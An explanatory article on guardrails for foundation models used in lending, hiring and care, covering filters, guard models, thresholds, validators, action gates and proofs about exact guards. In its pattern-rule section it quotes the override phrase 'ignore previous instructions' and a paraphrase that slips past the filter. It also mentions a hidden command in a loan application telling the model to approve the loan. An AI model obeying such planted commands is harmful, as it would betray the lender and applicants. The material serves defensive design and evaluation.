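# Guardrails for foundation models in hiring, lending and care: what layered safeguards can and cannot guarantee

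## What a guardrail is and which harms it is asked to prevent

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. The best-known kind is the large language model, which takes in and produces text. Banks, employers, clinics and schools now build these models into services whose output can affect someone's loan, job or treatment. Nobody can list in advance everything a model might write, so the organisations that deploy one add guardrails, which are mechanisms that restrict what the model receives, produces or does.

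A guardrail applies a policy, which is a stated rule that separates permitted inputs, outputs or actions from forbidden ones. "Never reveal another customer's data" and "give no advice on doses" are both policies. Most deployments run several guardrails at once. Each guardrail is called a layer, and a deployment's layers together form its stack.

Some definitions are narrower than this. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models Requires Systematic Design* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes a model's inputs or outputs and determines whether and how to act on them to reduce risk. That definition covers a filter but not the model's own training or the employee who reads a draft before it goes to a customer. The wider sense includes both, so it suits anyone who wants to know what the whole arrangement achieves. Checks at the moment of use also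 have limits. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) argues that if an agent (a model that acts through software tools) has badly scoped access to many tools, filtering alone will not usually make it safe, and that some controls belong in the system's architecture or in the design of human work.

### Where a layer can sit

For example, an applicant for a personal loan fills in a form with income, debts, employer and address, and adds a paragraph on what the money is for. The lender's model reads the application, proposes a decision and drafts the reasons the applicant will receive. The lender, or the company that built the model, can put a guardrail in any of seven places.

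| Layer | What it does | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer adjusts the model itself so that it tends to refuse or avoid certain content. | The model declines to write abuse about an applicant. |
| Instructions | The deployer adds text to the prompt that states how the model should behave. | The prompt tells the model to ignore race, sex and religion (an anti-bias instruction). |
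| Input filter | A check screens incoming text before the model processes it. | The filter stops an application with a hidden command to approve the loan. |
| Output filter | A check screens the model's text before it reaches anyone. | The filter holds back a letter that contains another customer's account number. |
| Application rules | Ordinary program code fixes the steps of the service and the form of its answers. | The program accepts only reasons from an approved list. |
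| Action gate | A check examines a proposed action before any software carries it out. | The gate blocks a write to the loan database when the file holds no credit report. |
| Human review | A person confirms, changes or overturns the result. | A loan officer reads every proposed refusal. |

Training affects everything the model writes but guarantees nothing about any particular letter, while the database check is dependable but covers only one missing document. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes this as a trade-off between layers with broad coverage but weak enforcement and layers with strong enforcement but limited scope. It reports that industry has converged on stacking both kinds of layer, and that the resulting stacks "rarely guarantee safety" because most of the layers work by rules of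 thumb and come with no proof of what they cover.

### Misses, false alarms and rare requests

Any layer can make two kinds of error: a miss, when it lets a forbidden item through, and a false alarm, when it blocks a permitted one. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) treats a policy as the set of forbidden outputs and calls a guard exact if it blocks all of those and passes everything else. Avoiding only one kind of error is trivial, since a guard can prevent all misses by blocking every output, or all false alarms by passing every output.

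Recall and precision measure how well a real guard performs. Recall is the share of forbidden items that the guard catches. Precision is the share of items it flags that are actually forbidden. *TRACE* (2026) defines precision this way for a benchmark of guard models, which are separate models that judge whether a text breaks a policy.

Precision depends heavily on how rare the forbidden items are. Suppose 10,000 requests reach the lender's system in a month and 100 of them are forbidden, say attempts to extract other customers' records. The input filter catches 95 of the 100, a recall of 95%, and wrongly blocks only 2% of the remaining 9,900, or 198 requests. It therefore blocks 293 requests in total. Its precision is 95/293, or about 32%, so about two in three blocked requests are legitimate.

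Nothing is wrong with this filter; a small percentage of a very large group simply outweighs a large percentage of a small one. If *p* is the share of forbidden requests, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *r p* / (*r p* + *f* (1 − *p*)).

With the same *r* and *f*, precision rises to 84% when one request in ten is forbidden and drops below 5% when one in a thousand is.

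Published results need the same correction, because the mixture in a test set can be very different from the mixture in real traffic. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), an input filter called Jev blocked 698 of 720 harmful prompts and 24 of 250 harmless ones, so almost 97% of its alarms were correct. If it blocked harmful and harmless prompts at the same rates but only one request in a hundred were harmful, about 9% of its alarms would be correct. It would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic, since the harmless prompts came from XSTest, a collection that its makers wrote to look dangerous. The filter reduced the share of harmful prompts that the system answered from 73.2% to 2.4%, but increased refusals of harmless prompts from 1.2% to 10.8%.

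High precision can also make a guard look better than it is. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), OpenAI's moderation service, which classifies text into categories of harm, blocked only 46% of the harmful medical queries, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If one query in a hundred were harmful, 10,000 queries would produce about 46 correct alarms and 10 false ones, a precision of 82%, even though the filter lets through more than half of the harmful queries. *TRACE* explains that precision and recall need to be read together because a guard can reach high precision by flagging only a small part of the unsafe content.

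The right balance between misses and false alarms depends on the harm each can do. At the lender, a miss might expose a stranger's bank records, and a false alarm might delay a payment due to an honest applicant by a week.

### Harm in a text and harm in a pattern of decisions

Counting misses and false alarms item by item suits one kind of harm, where the text itself does the damage, as with an insult or a recommendation to double a dose of medicine. A competent reader who knows the policy can tell from that text alone whether it breaks the rule.

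Other harms lie in how decisions differ between groups. Suppose the lender's model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from one ethnic group and 450 of 1,000 from another, although the two groups' finances are much the same. Each of the 550 refusal letters to the second group may be polite, correct about the applicant's debts and free of any mention of ethnicity. The harm is in the difference between the two approval rates, which a reviewer can't see by reading a single letter.

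Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, call harms such as loan denial allocative and harms such as reinforcing stereotypes representational. Dong and colleagues make the same distinction from an engineering perspective. They expect any settled definition of fairness to be "distribution-based, rather than point-based", so testing for it means estimating and comparing distributions of outputs, whereas an offensive reply can be judged from a single output. Auditors can make such comparisons with a paired test, which submits the same case twice and changes only a protected trait or a proxy for it.

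Research on hiring and lending borrows its terms for these harms from discrimination law. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait such as race, sex or disability. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, describes disparate impact in lending as a policy that a bank applies to all applicants but that disproportionately excludes or burdens some of them on a prohibited basis. Disparate impact does not require proof of intent, but a gap in outcomes is not enough to prove it. The gap may be lawful if the lender can show a legitimate business need for the criterion that produces it.

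When a neutral practice produces an unequal result, it often does so through a proxy variable, a feature that looks neutral but carries information about a protected trait. Neighbourhood is the standard example. A lender can delete ethnicity from the form and still give the model much of the same information through the address, the employer's name or a remark about a congregation in the free-text paragraph.

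Whether disparate impact should count as discrimination in American credit is now in dispute. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the federal rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and for decades those rules recognised an "effects test". The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published in April, removes that test. Under the new text, the act covers neutral criteria only if they are proxies that a creditor designed or applied "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by protected trait. The rule takes effect on 21 July 2026, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Claims based on effects remain available under the main federal statutes on employment and housing, where the Supreme Court has upheld them, so the change matters little for hiring. It is likely to matter most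 for credit cards, car finance and personal loans, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). The rule does not change state laws. On 29 October two organisations sued to overturn it, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them.

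If the personal lender's model comes to rely on postcode without anyone planning it, the practice seems to fall outside the federal credit rule, but a state court may still treat it as discrimination. The effect on refused applicants is the same whether or not the law counts it as discrimination.

### What makes a domain socially sensitive

Ramnauth and colleagues call education, mental health care and support for people with disabilities "socially sensitive". These areas have no agreed formal measure of success, and outcomes depend on emotion and social norms. They give the example of a system that offers calming techniques in a clinic's waiting room. A generic reply that would pass a content filter can still seem dismissive to a frightened patient and make the anxiety worse.

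They set finance apart as a field where accuracy is what counts, but lending and hiring share most of the difficulties of the other domains. The consequences fall on the person being judged, who seldom chose the model and may not know about it. People also disagree about the norms. Dong and colleagues observe that fairness and toxicity are hard to define precisely without a concrete context, and that a general rule can be wrong for a particular field. A crime prevention system, for example, has to be able to discuss guns. In lending, the disagreement is about substance as well as wording. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most commenters opposed it, and the bureau adopted it unchanged. A lender that had written its fairness policy around the effects test in June was enforcing a different standard from federal credit law by August.

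Errors in these domains are also hard to detect and reverse. Refused applicants see only their own letters and cannot compare them with those others received. The lender learns whether approved borrowers repay but not whether the people it turned away would have, so it cannot tell from its records which refusals were wrong. By the time anyone compares refusal rates, the flat or job has gone to someone else.

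### How the surveys divide the field

Surveys mostly classify guardrails by how they are built. Ramnauth and colleagues group them by location: training, prompting and control of text generation, external filters, application frameworks, and checks on an agent's actions. Their scheme has no separate category for human review. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes input from output guardrails and, among output guardrails, pattern-matching rules from classifiers that are themselves models. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) divides the guardrails around a model into neural ones, which generalise from examples, and symbolic ones, which deduce a result from explicit rules. These two categories overlap, since several products advertised as using fixed rules rely on a language model to write or apply them.

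Dong and colleagues list what a deployer may require: fairness, protection of privacy and copyright, control of hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), and freedom from unintended responses such as hate speech. For each requirement, they describe how researchers probe models for weaknesses, retrain them, or work on their inputs and outputs. A longer survey by much the same team, *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024), compares six software frameworks on eight properties. All six get a tick for hallucination and for toxicity, three get one for fairness, and none gets one for robustness. A tick means only that a framework has some function for that purpose, so the comparison does not show whether the people affected by a decision are better off. The journal version, *Safeguarding large language models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2025), has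 a similar structure, covering existing mechanisms, properties to enforce, attacks and defences, and open design problems.

Effects on people get much less attention, both in work on guardrails and in AI evaluation more broadly. Rismani and colleagues collected 791 measures from 257 papers that proposed ways to check AI systems against ethical principles. Of these measures, 57.3% assess the model and 42.6% its output (some assess both), while 25.4% assess the interaction between output and user. Among the 367 fairness measures, 321 assess the model or the output. They found little documentation of how the measures relate to harm that users experience, or of what score should lead a deployer to change its plans. Their database search ended with papers from August 2023, before most of today's guard models existed, so the counts reflect the evaluation practices that guardrail research inherited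 better than its latest tests.

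## How filters, classifiers and policy layers work

Each technical layer receives only part of what passes through a service, so it can catch only the problems that appear there. One application to the lender will serve as the example for each layer. The applicant asks for $9,000 to replace a delivery van. Her form gives her name, Social Security number, income and debts. In the free-text paragraph, she explains that a member of her Korean church has lent her a car until June.

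### Pattern rules and removal of personal data

The form first passes through rules that match strings of characters. One rule replaces any nine digits in groups of three, two and four, the format of a Social Security number, with a placeholder. Another blocks any application that contains "ignore previous instructions", a common opening for hidden commands. The lender's engineers can predict exactly what such a rule will match and can change it in minutes, and it adds almost no delay.

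Pattern rules don't account for meaning. *Foundation Models as Guardrails* (Nguyen, Kavumba et al., 2025) reports that these rules often fail on context, paraphrase and new kinds of attack. The number rule fails if the applicant types full stops between the digits, and the command rule fails on "disregard what you were told".

Names follow no fixed pattern, so removal tools usually find them with a small language model that labels people, places and organisations. Removing a name takes away a strong signal of gender and ethnicity. *Do Your Guardrails Even Guard?* (Das Antar, Huan and Banovic, 2025) reports preliminary tests in which language models inferred gender from names with an F1 score of 0.90 and ethnicity with 0.98. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) The paper warns that proxies such as education and work history remain. The remark about the church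 also remains in the loan application. A stricter tool could delete that remark, but this would also remove the explanation of how the applicant is keeping her business running.

### Guard models

The next layer classifies text by its meaning. Meta's Llama Guard set the design that most later guard models follow. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, took a language model with seven billion parameters and trained it on conversations that Meta's own testers had labelled. Its input has four parts:

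- an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the assistant's
- a numbered list of categories, each with a description of what it forbids and allows
- the conversation
- the required format of the answer

The model then writes "safe" or "unsafe". If it writes "unsafe", it also lists the numbers of the categories the text violates. In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer is unsafe under "criminal planning".

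The original list has six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm and criminal planning. A deployer can edit the list without retraining the guard. To make such edits work, Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted a violated category from a training example and changed the correct answer to "safe". This taught the guard to ignore harms that are not on the list.

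The van application falls under none of the six categories, and neither would a polite letter that refuses the loan for a bad reason. The hate category covers statements that advocate discrimination, and the letter contains none. The guard receives only the text, not the applicant's bank records or the letters that other applicants received.

Later guards cover more categories and languages. According to *Bielik Guard* (2026), Llama Guard 3 has 14 hazard categories. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard handles 119 languages and adds a middle verdict, "controversial". Granite Guardian also checks for social bias and for claims that the supplied documents don't support. *Exstill* (2026) compares its developer's own Polyglot-DC guards with four public guards, including Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, on 72,229 test items. On one measure, the larger Polyglot-DC guard flagged 9.8% of harmless content,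 while gpt-oss-safeguard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. The ranking needs some caution because the developer of Polyglot-DC ran the test, but false alarms on that scale would be expensive for any lender.

Guard models can be fast because a verdict needs only one word. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports a median of 19 to 25 milliseconds per check in a production system, excluding network time. Some newer guards write no words. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) built a guard with 0.3 billion parameters that scores every category in a single pass over the text. They report accuracy competitive with guards 23 to 90 times its size and delays up to 17 times shorter. *Opir* (2026), which presents a rival classifier, argues that small guards of this type lose some coverage and accuracy.

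### Where to set the threshold

Behind the one-word verdict there is a number. A language model gives every candidate word a score before it writes one. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, use a standard formula to turn the scores *z* for the two possible verdicts into a probability:

*p* = exp(*z*<sub>unsafe</sub>) / (exp(*z*<sub>unsafe</sub>) + exp(*z*<sub>safe</sub>)).

The system raises an alarm if *p* is at least some threshold *t*. With scores of 1 for "unsafe" and 2 for "safe", *p* is about 0.27, so the text passes if *t* is 0.5 and triggers an alarm if *t* is 0.2.

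Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more forbidden texts but also blocks more permitted ones. Suppose a miss does *k* times as much harm as a false alarm, and *p* is the probability that a text is forbidden. Letting the text through then has an expected harm of *pk*, and blocking it has an expected harm of 1 − *p*, so the best threshold is 1/(*k* + 1). A lender that considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm would set the threshold at 0.1.

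That calculation requires *p* to be a true probability, which a guard's score often isn't. Deployers therefore test thresholds on labelled examples. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) capped false alarms at 3% of permitted messages and chose a threshold of 0.42, which gave 2.7% false alarms and 2.0% misses. Its filter, classifier and later checks together took at most 118 milliseconds in 95% of cases.

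Changing a guard's threshold is not enough to make it work well under a different policy. Ding and colleagues sorted 4,000 test items into five levels of severity and applied three policies to them. The strict policy permits only benign texts, while the loose one also permits texts of low and moderate severity. Even with a separate threshold for each policy, Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts was 19.2% lower under the loose policy than under the strict one.

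Part of that drop occurs because half of the test items count as unsafe under the strict policy and only a quarter under the loose one, which lowers precision even if the guard is equally accurate. A guard with 85% recall and a 15% false-alarm rate under both policies would score 0.85 on the first and 0.74 on the second. The rest probably comes from training on yes-or-no labels, from which a guard learns how certain a violation is but very little about how serious it is. A mild but unmistakable insult can then score higher than a disguised request for help with fraud, so no threshold can block the request without also blocking the insult. Ding and colleagues trained their own guard to give a severity score from 0 to 100, with suggested thresholds of 20, 40 and 60.

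Thresholds can also go out of date. Some guards are probes, small classifiers that read the internal activity of the main model, so an update to that model changes their input. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) counts an unchanged threshold as damaged if an update at least doubles the rate of false alarms or at least halves it. A drop in false alarms can mean that the guard has stopped raising alarms in general.

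A lender that uses a vendor's safety filter has less control over it than one that runs its own. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) note in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that some closed services, including Azure's, return no probability scores, so some standard measures of accuracy can't be calculated. They add that developers who control their own safety tools face less risk from unexpected model updates.

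### A guard model in a school service

In *Building a Domain-specific Guardrail Model in Production*, Niknazar, Haley and colleagues (2024) describe these choices for an American school platform. They wanted a guard to label queries to a classroom chatbot as appropriate or inappropriate, with a median delay of one second for shorter inputs. They started with 120 safe topics (such as the advantages of recycling), 100 unsafe topics (such as racist ideologies) and 50 topics they considered controversial or irrelevant (such as divorce and separation). They built 23,304 queries from these topics and used some of them for training.

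The best of four base models, Mistral 7B, caught 72.5% of inappropriate queries and wrongly flagged 5.2% of appropriate ones. Adding long passages to the training data raised these figures to 80.8% and 7.6%. Cutting the guard's instructions from 397 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 100 and replacing its detailed answer with a short code made it faster, but it then caught only 74.2% of inappropriate queries. False alarms fell to 6.4%. In a separate speed test on a cheaper graphics processor, the untuned Mistral model took a median of 570 milliseconds.

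The team also checked for bias by swapping male pronouns for female ones, and white American names for Black American ones, in two public sets of comments. Accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. This is reassuring about overall accuracy, but verdicts on individual comments could still have changed in both directions and offset each other.

The guard would probably block a child's question to the chatbot about their parents' separation, and this would be counted as a correct block in the statistics. Training the guard better would make it block such questions more reliably. To allow them, the people who wrote the list of topics would have to change it.

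### Guards that read the deployer's policy

Lenders have rules that no general list of harms contains, such as "a refusal letter must not refer to the applicant's religion". Some recent guards take a policy containing such rules as part of their input, so a compliance officer can change the guard by editing a document. *SingGuard* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes a guard that checks a text against each rule and reports which one it breaks. Its developers trained it on the same text paired with different versions of a rule, where adding an exemption, for instance, could change the correct answer from "unsafe" to "safe". Under changing rules, the guard was 74.2% accurate, compared with 64.7% for a general model of similar design. Like Llama Guard, it may miss a harm that the policy does not mention.

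*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of the same ability. A model receives a conversation between a user and a chatbot, along with a numbered policy, and must list every rule the conversation breaks. The benchmark has 1,000 conversations in ten areas, including discrimination, fraud and privacy, each paired with three policies of increasing difficulty.

The easiest policies have about 16 rules, which the model can judge separately. Some are distractors that concern the same topic but don't apply to anything in the conversation. Mid-level policies have about 29 rules, some of which change the effect of others. At the lender, an exception might allow a letter to mention a church if the church is the applicant's employer, and a conditional rule might require large print if the applicant has mentioned poor eyesight. The hardest policies have a similar structure but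 use invented concepts that the policy defines, so the model can't rely on what it knows about safety rules.

The table gives the share of cases in which a model listed exactly the right rules.

| Model and method | Separate rules | Rules that interact | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy at once | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
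| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Exact match is a strict standard, because the average conversation breaks between five and seven rules and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. A lender that only wants to hold back bad letters needs the guard to detect just one violation in each. The labels are also imperfect, since language models produced them and experts who reviewed a sample agreed with a little over 90%. Stronger models have also come out since. Even so, the specialised guard's drop from 38.6% to 2.0% is too large for any of this to explain. Lending policies normally contain exceptions and conditions, and this guard could hardly apply them when given the whole document.

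It did far better with one rule at a time, but Zhang and colleagues had already placed the relevant exceptions and conditions beside each rule for that test. Someone at the lender would have to do the same, and a policy of 29 rules would need 29 checks for each letter.

The errors at the easiest level often came from matching words without checking who said them or whether the sentence denied them. Such a guard might flag a letter that says "we did not take your church membership into account" as evidence that membership was considered. The wording and order of the policy's rules also matter. *LPG* (2026) found that reordering the rules alone changed the accuracy of one fast guard, DynaGuard, by up to 7.4 percentage points. A compliance officer therefore needs to retest the guard after any edit to the policy, even one that looks trivial.

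Letting a guard reason in writing before it answers improves accuracy, but *LPG* found that it makes guards more than ten times slower. Several designs therefore aim to use reasoning only when it helps. SingGuard has a mode that gives a quick verdict first and reasons further only in doubtful cases. *AdaGuard* (2026) trains a guard to choose for each rule whether to reason, and reports that without one part of the training method, the guard soon reasoned about nearly everything. Speed matters less at the lender than in a live conversation, because ten more seconds make little difference to an applicant who waits a day for a letter.

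### Programmable rules and validators

A framework such as NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails connects these checks. Developers use a small language called Colang to specify which topics the service handles, what step follows each kind of message, and which checks run before and after the model. The lender could set a fixed reply to questions about tax and require that the figures in every letter be checked before it goes out.

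The checks on a finished draft are called validators. Some are ordinary code that could, for example, compare the debt in the letter with the debt in the applicant's file. A guard model given only the letter cannot do this. Other validators ask a language model a question, such as whether the tone is respectful, and make the same kinds of mistakes as any guard model. Ramnauth and colleagues point out that the strength of the whole framework depends on each validator, and that many layers can slow a service down and irritate its users. Comparing two numbers takes almost no time, but each validator that calls a model adds a wait unless the calls run in parallel.

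Even a perfect comparison of figures shows only that the figures in the letter are correct. If the letter cites high debt as the reason for refusal and the debt figure is correct, the validator passes it, even if debt had nothing to do with the model's decision.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding enforces a required format while the model is writing, whereas validators check a finished draft. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The decoding program sets the probability of any token that would break the format to zero, scales up the rest so that they add up to one, and picks from those.

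Suppose the lender's format allows only "approve", "refuse" and "refer". For the van application, the model puts 6% of its probability on "approve", 3% on "refuse", 1% on "refer" and 90% on phrases such as "it depends on". The program removes those phrases and rescales the rest, so the three decisions get 60%, 30% and 10%. The most likely output is now "approve", although without the format the model would probably have given a qualified answer.

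Software libraries such as Outlines compile a format into an efficient procedure of this kind. Ramnauth and colleagues say the result guarantees valid syntax, which holds if the model finishes before reaching its length limit. The output can still be false, because "insufficient income" can be a permitted reason code even when it is untrue of this applicant. The researchers also warn that a badly fitting format can make the output less faithful. If the approved list has no code for "we could not verify the van dealer's quote", the model has to choose a wrong one. The developer who writes the format can add the missing code, and the extra delay is usually small.

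### Action gates

The model's decision has no effect until software acts on it. In an agent, the model proposes an action as a structured request, for example to record a refusal with reason code 12 for application 4471. An action gate checks the request against fixed conditions and the lender's records. It can require a credit report in the file, a loan below a certain amount or the approval of a named officer.

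The gate works only if there is no other route to the database. If the model's own account has permission to write there, a request that bypasses the gate will succeed. The people who manage the database and its permissions should therefore control the gate, rather than those who write the prompts. Looking up a record normally takes much less time than calling a model.

A gate checks conditions written in code, and these may be met even when their purpose is not. "The file holds a credit report" is true even if the report belongs to another person with the same name. If the model refuses the van loan because of the remark about the church, its request to the database looks the same to the gate as one for a sound refusal.

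### What happens after an alarm

How a service responds when a safeguard flags a problem affects both safety and the person waiting. The service can refuse outright, delete the offending part, ask the model for a new draft, send the case to an employee or switch to another model. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, for example, can block or redact content. Guardrails AI, another framework, can prompt the model again until the draft passes every check, according to Nguyen and colleagues.

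Each new draft is another chance for the check to miss something. Suppose that 80% of the model's drafts for a difficult file are forbidden, and that the check catches 90% of those and never blocks a good draft. If the service stops at the first alarm, a forbidden letter goes out 8% of the time. If it retries until a draft passes, that rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.20), or about 29%. Telling the model what was wrong may improve later drafts, but it is safer to limit the retries and then hand the file to an employee.

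According to Anthropic's June 2026 launch announcement for Claude Fable 5, separate classifiers look for requests related to cybersecurity, to biology and chemistry, and to distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor). When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and the user receives a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions in early data. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously and expected them to catch some harmless requests. When it restored access to Claude Fable 5 after a suspension, Anthropic added a classifier that flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

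The arrangement continues with Fable 5.2, and Anthropic advises against using the Fable models for professional biology research for now. For most people, an answer from a slightly weaker model is better than a refusal. But it could cause a problem in lending. If an application from a small chemistry supplier triggered the classifier, a different model would assess it from the one that assessed the van loan, and the lender could not change the classifier. The lender's engineers would also have to check for blocked requests. According to Anthropic's developer guide, these return the ordinary success code, 200, with "refusal" as the reason for stopping, so a program that checks only for error codes could treat them as normal results.

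### Finding out which guardrail does the work

When several guardrails run at once, a good overall result doesn't show which of them produced it. The direct way to find out is to test every on/off combination, but *n* guardrails have 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations. Das Antar and colleagues developed a method that estimates each guardrail's contribution. Their guardrails are all instructions in the prompt, so the results don't directly apply to filters or gates, although the same logic could.

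The study used 4,870 résumés, half rated "high" quality and half "low", and seven instructions to the model GPT-4o. Three instructions describe what makes a good résumé. Three tell the model to ignore the applicant's name, gender or ethnicity. The last is a deliberately wrong instruction to recommend candidates with less experience and more gaps in employment. Testing all 128 combinations of instructions on every résumé would have taken 623,360 queries, so the study ran 102,400 and trained a small network to imitate the model's answers.

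The method gives each instruction a probability θ of being switched on, starting from a belief centred on one half. It then repeats four steps thousands of times:

1. Propose a new set of values for θ.
2. Toss a weighted coin for each instruction to decide whether it is on.
3. Collect the ratings and compare their distribution with that of the expert ratings.
4. Accept or reject the proposal, favouring values that bring the two distributions closer.

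An instruction seems to help if its average θ ends up well above 0.5, and to hurt or be redundant if it ends up well below. When all seven instructions were tested together, the most specific description of a good résumé averaged 0.64, the other two descriptions averaged 0.37 and 0.36, and the deliberate mistake averaged 0.35. When Das Antar and colleagues tested the other two descriptions without the most specific one, they averaged 0.54 and 0.58. The same instruction can be useful in one set and redundant in another, so a lender that adds a guardrail should measure the old ones again.

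The estimates are imprecise. The 94% interval for the best instruction runs from 0.25 to 1 and overlaps widely with the interval for the deliberate mistake, which runs from almost 0 to 0.75. The comparison in the third step is also crude. With only two possible ratings, the distribution amounts to the share of résumés rated "high", so a model that rated exactly the wrong half "high" would match it perfectly. Das Antar and colleagues therefore checked accuracy separately. F1 was 0.65 with no instructions, 0.68 with the best fixed combination and 0.71 when a fresh set of coin tosses chose the instructions for each résumé. An employer or lender could hardly use the last version, because two people with identical files might be judged under different instructions.

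## Three meanings of "guarantee": exact enforcement, statistical bounds and measured reliability

A vendor that tells the lender its guardrail "guarantees" compliant letters could mean any of three things. Exact enforcement means no misses and no false alarms. A statistical bound is a proved limit on the average error rate, and it holds only if future cases resemble the ones used to set the guardrail's threshold. Measured reliability is the error rate observed on a particular test set. Each rests on different evidence and can fail for different reasons, so the lender needs to know which one the vendor means.

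### When an exact guard can exist

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove when exact enforcement is possible. They model a language model as a generator, a program that turns a prompt and some random choices into an output. The generator is "full" if every finite string of characters is a possible output. They write *B* for the set of strings the policy forbids. A guard is a program that receives the prompt and the output and always finishes with a verdict of "block" or "pass". The guard may itself be a language model.

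A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, and permissive if it passes every permitted output. An exact guard is both. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can take any string and correctly determine, in finite time, whether the policy forbids it.

Under the theorem, a full generator can have an exact guard only if the policy is decidable, and every decidable policy has one. If the policy is undecidable, any guard makes infinitely many errors, and a sound guard raises infinitely many false alarms.

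Half of the proof is immediate, because an algorithm that decides *B* can serve as the guard. For the other half, suppose that *F* is an exact guard and take any string *w*. Run the generator on every combination of prompt and random choices, in a fixed order, until one of them produces *w*. The search must end because the generator is full. Call the prompt that it finds π(*w*), and run *F* on π(*w*) and *w*. Since *F* is exact, it passes *w* precisely when *w* is permitted. In symbols, the set

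*D* = {*w* : *F*(π(*w*), *w*) = pass}

contains every string outside *B* and no string in *B*. Both steps always finish, so together they are an algorithm that decides *B*.

Any guard for an undecidable policy must make infinitely many errors. If it made only finitely many, an engineer could in principle list them and reverse the verdict on each. The corrected procedure would then decide the policy, which is impossible. A sound guard makes no misses, so its infinitely many errors must all be false alarms.

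### Decidable and undecidable policies

Rules about the form of a text are usually decidable. A program can check for a finite list of banned phrases in one pass through the text. It can also check that every opening bracket has a matching closing one, a rule that simple patterns can't express.

Rules about what a program will do are harder to enforce exactly. Suppose the lender's model also writes small programs for the back office, and the policy forbids any program that deletes a loan record. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Take any program *e* and build a new one that runs *e* without touching the records and then, if *e* stops, deletes a loan record. The new program breaks the policy exactly when *e* stops. A guard that could tell, for every program, whether it breaks the policy could therefore also tell whether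 any program stops, so no such guard exists.

Amer and colleagues extend this argument to every policy that judges programs only by the actions they perform, except the two trivial ones that forbid everything or nothing. Restricting the programs can remove the difficulty. If a limit on the number of steps can be computed from every program's text, the guard can run each program in a sealed environment and observe its actions.

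Truth can also be undecidable. It follows from Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem that no algorithm can separate all the true statements from the false ones in arithmetic with addition and multiplication, though an algorithm can do so for arithmetic with addition alone. A policy that mentions truth can therefore still be decidable, and checking most of the figures in a loan letter only requires comparing them with the file.

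Amer and colleagues also consider a policy that forbids messages leading the recipient to a harmful act. They prove that this policy is undecidable when the recipient carries out every program encoded in a message, exactly and with unlimited time and memory. No applicant or loan officer behaves like that, and they note that the result "is not a theorem about persuasion".

### How far the theorem reaches

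Deployed models stop at some maximum length, so they are not full. A length limit leaves only finitely many possible outputs, and a finite policy is always decidable, at worst by looking up each string in a table. So an exact guard exists for the lender's letters, whatever the policy. But a table of every 1,000-character string would be too large to build, since an alphabet of 30 characters gives about 10<sup>1477</sup> of them. Amer and colleagues also prove that for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can construct the right guard for every length limit. They add that this does not mean the guard for any particular system requires a lot of computation. The theorem also doesn't imply that this lender's guard must fail.

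Infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare in use. For any probability distribution over outputs and any small δ > 0, some finite set of strings has total probability above 1 − δ. A guard that passes only the permitted strings in that set is sound, and it blocks a permitted output with probability below δ. Such a guard exists for every policy, so the theorem sets no minimum on average error. But someone has to know which strings in the set are permitted, and for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can determine this for every such set.

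If a full generator has infinitely many forbidden outputs, no algorithm can tell from the code of an arbitrary guard whether that guard is sound, even when the rule it enforces is just a list of banned phrases. An engineer can still prove that a particular guard is sound, so a certifier would have to ask for that proof.

Average error matters less when someone is choosing the inputs on purpose. Suppose a share *q* of uses comes from an adversary, who gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability σ, and each success costs at least λ. If no other use produces a negative loss, the expected loss per use is at least

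*q* σ λ.

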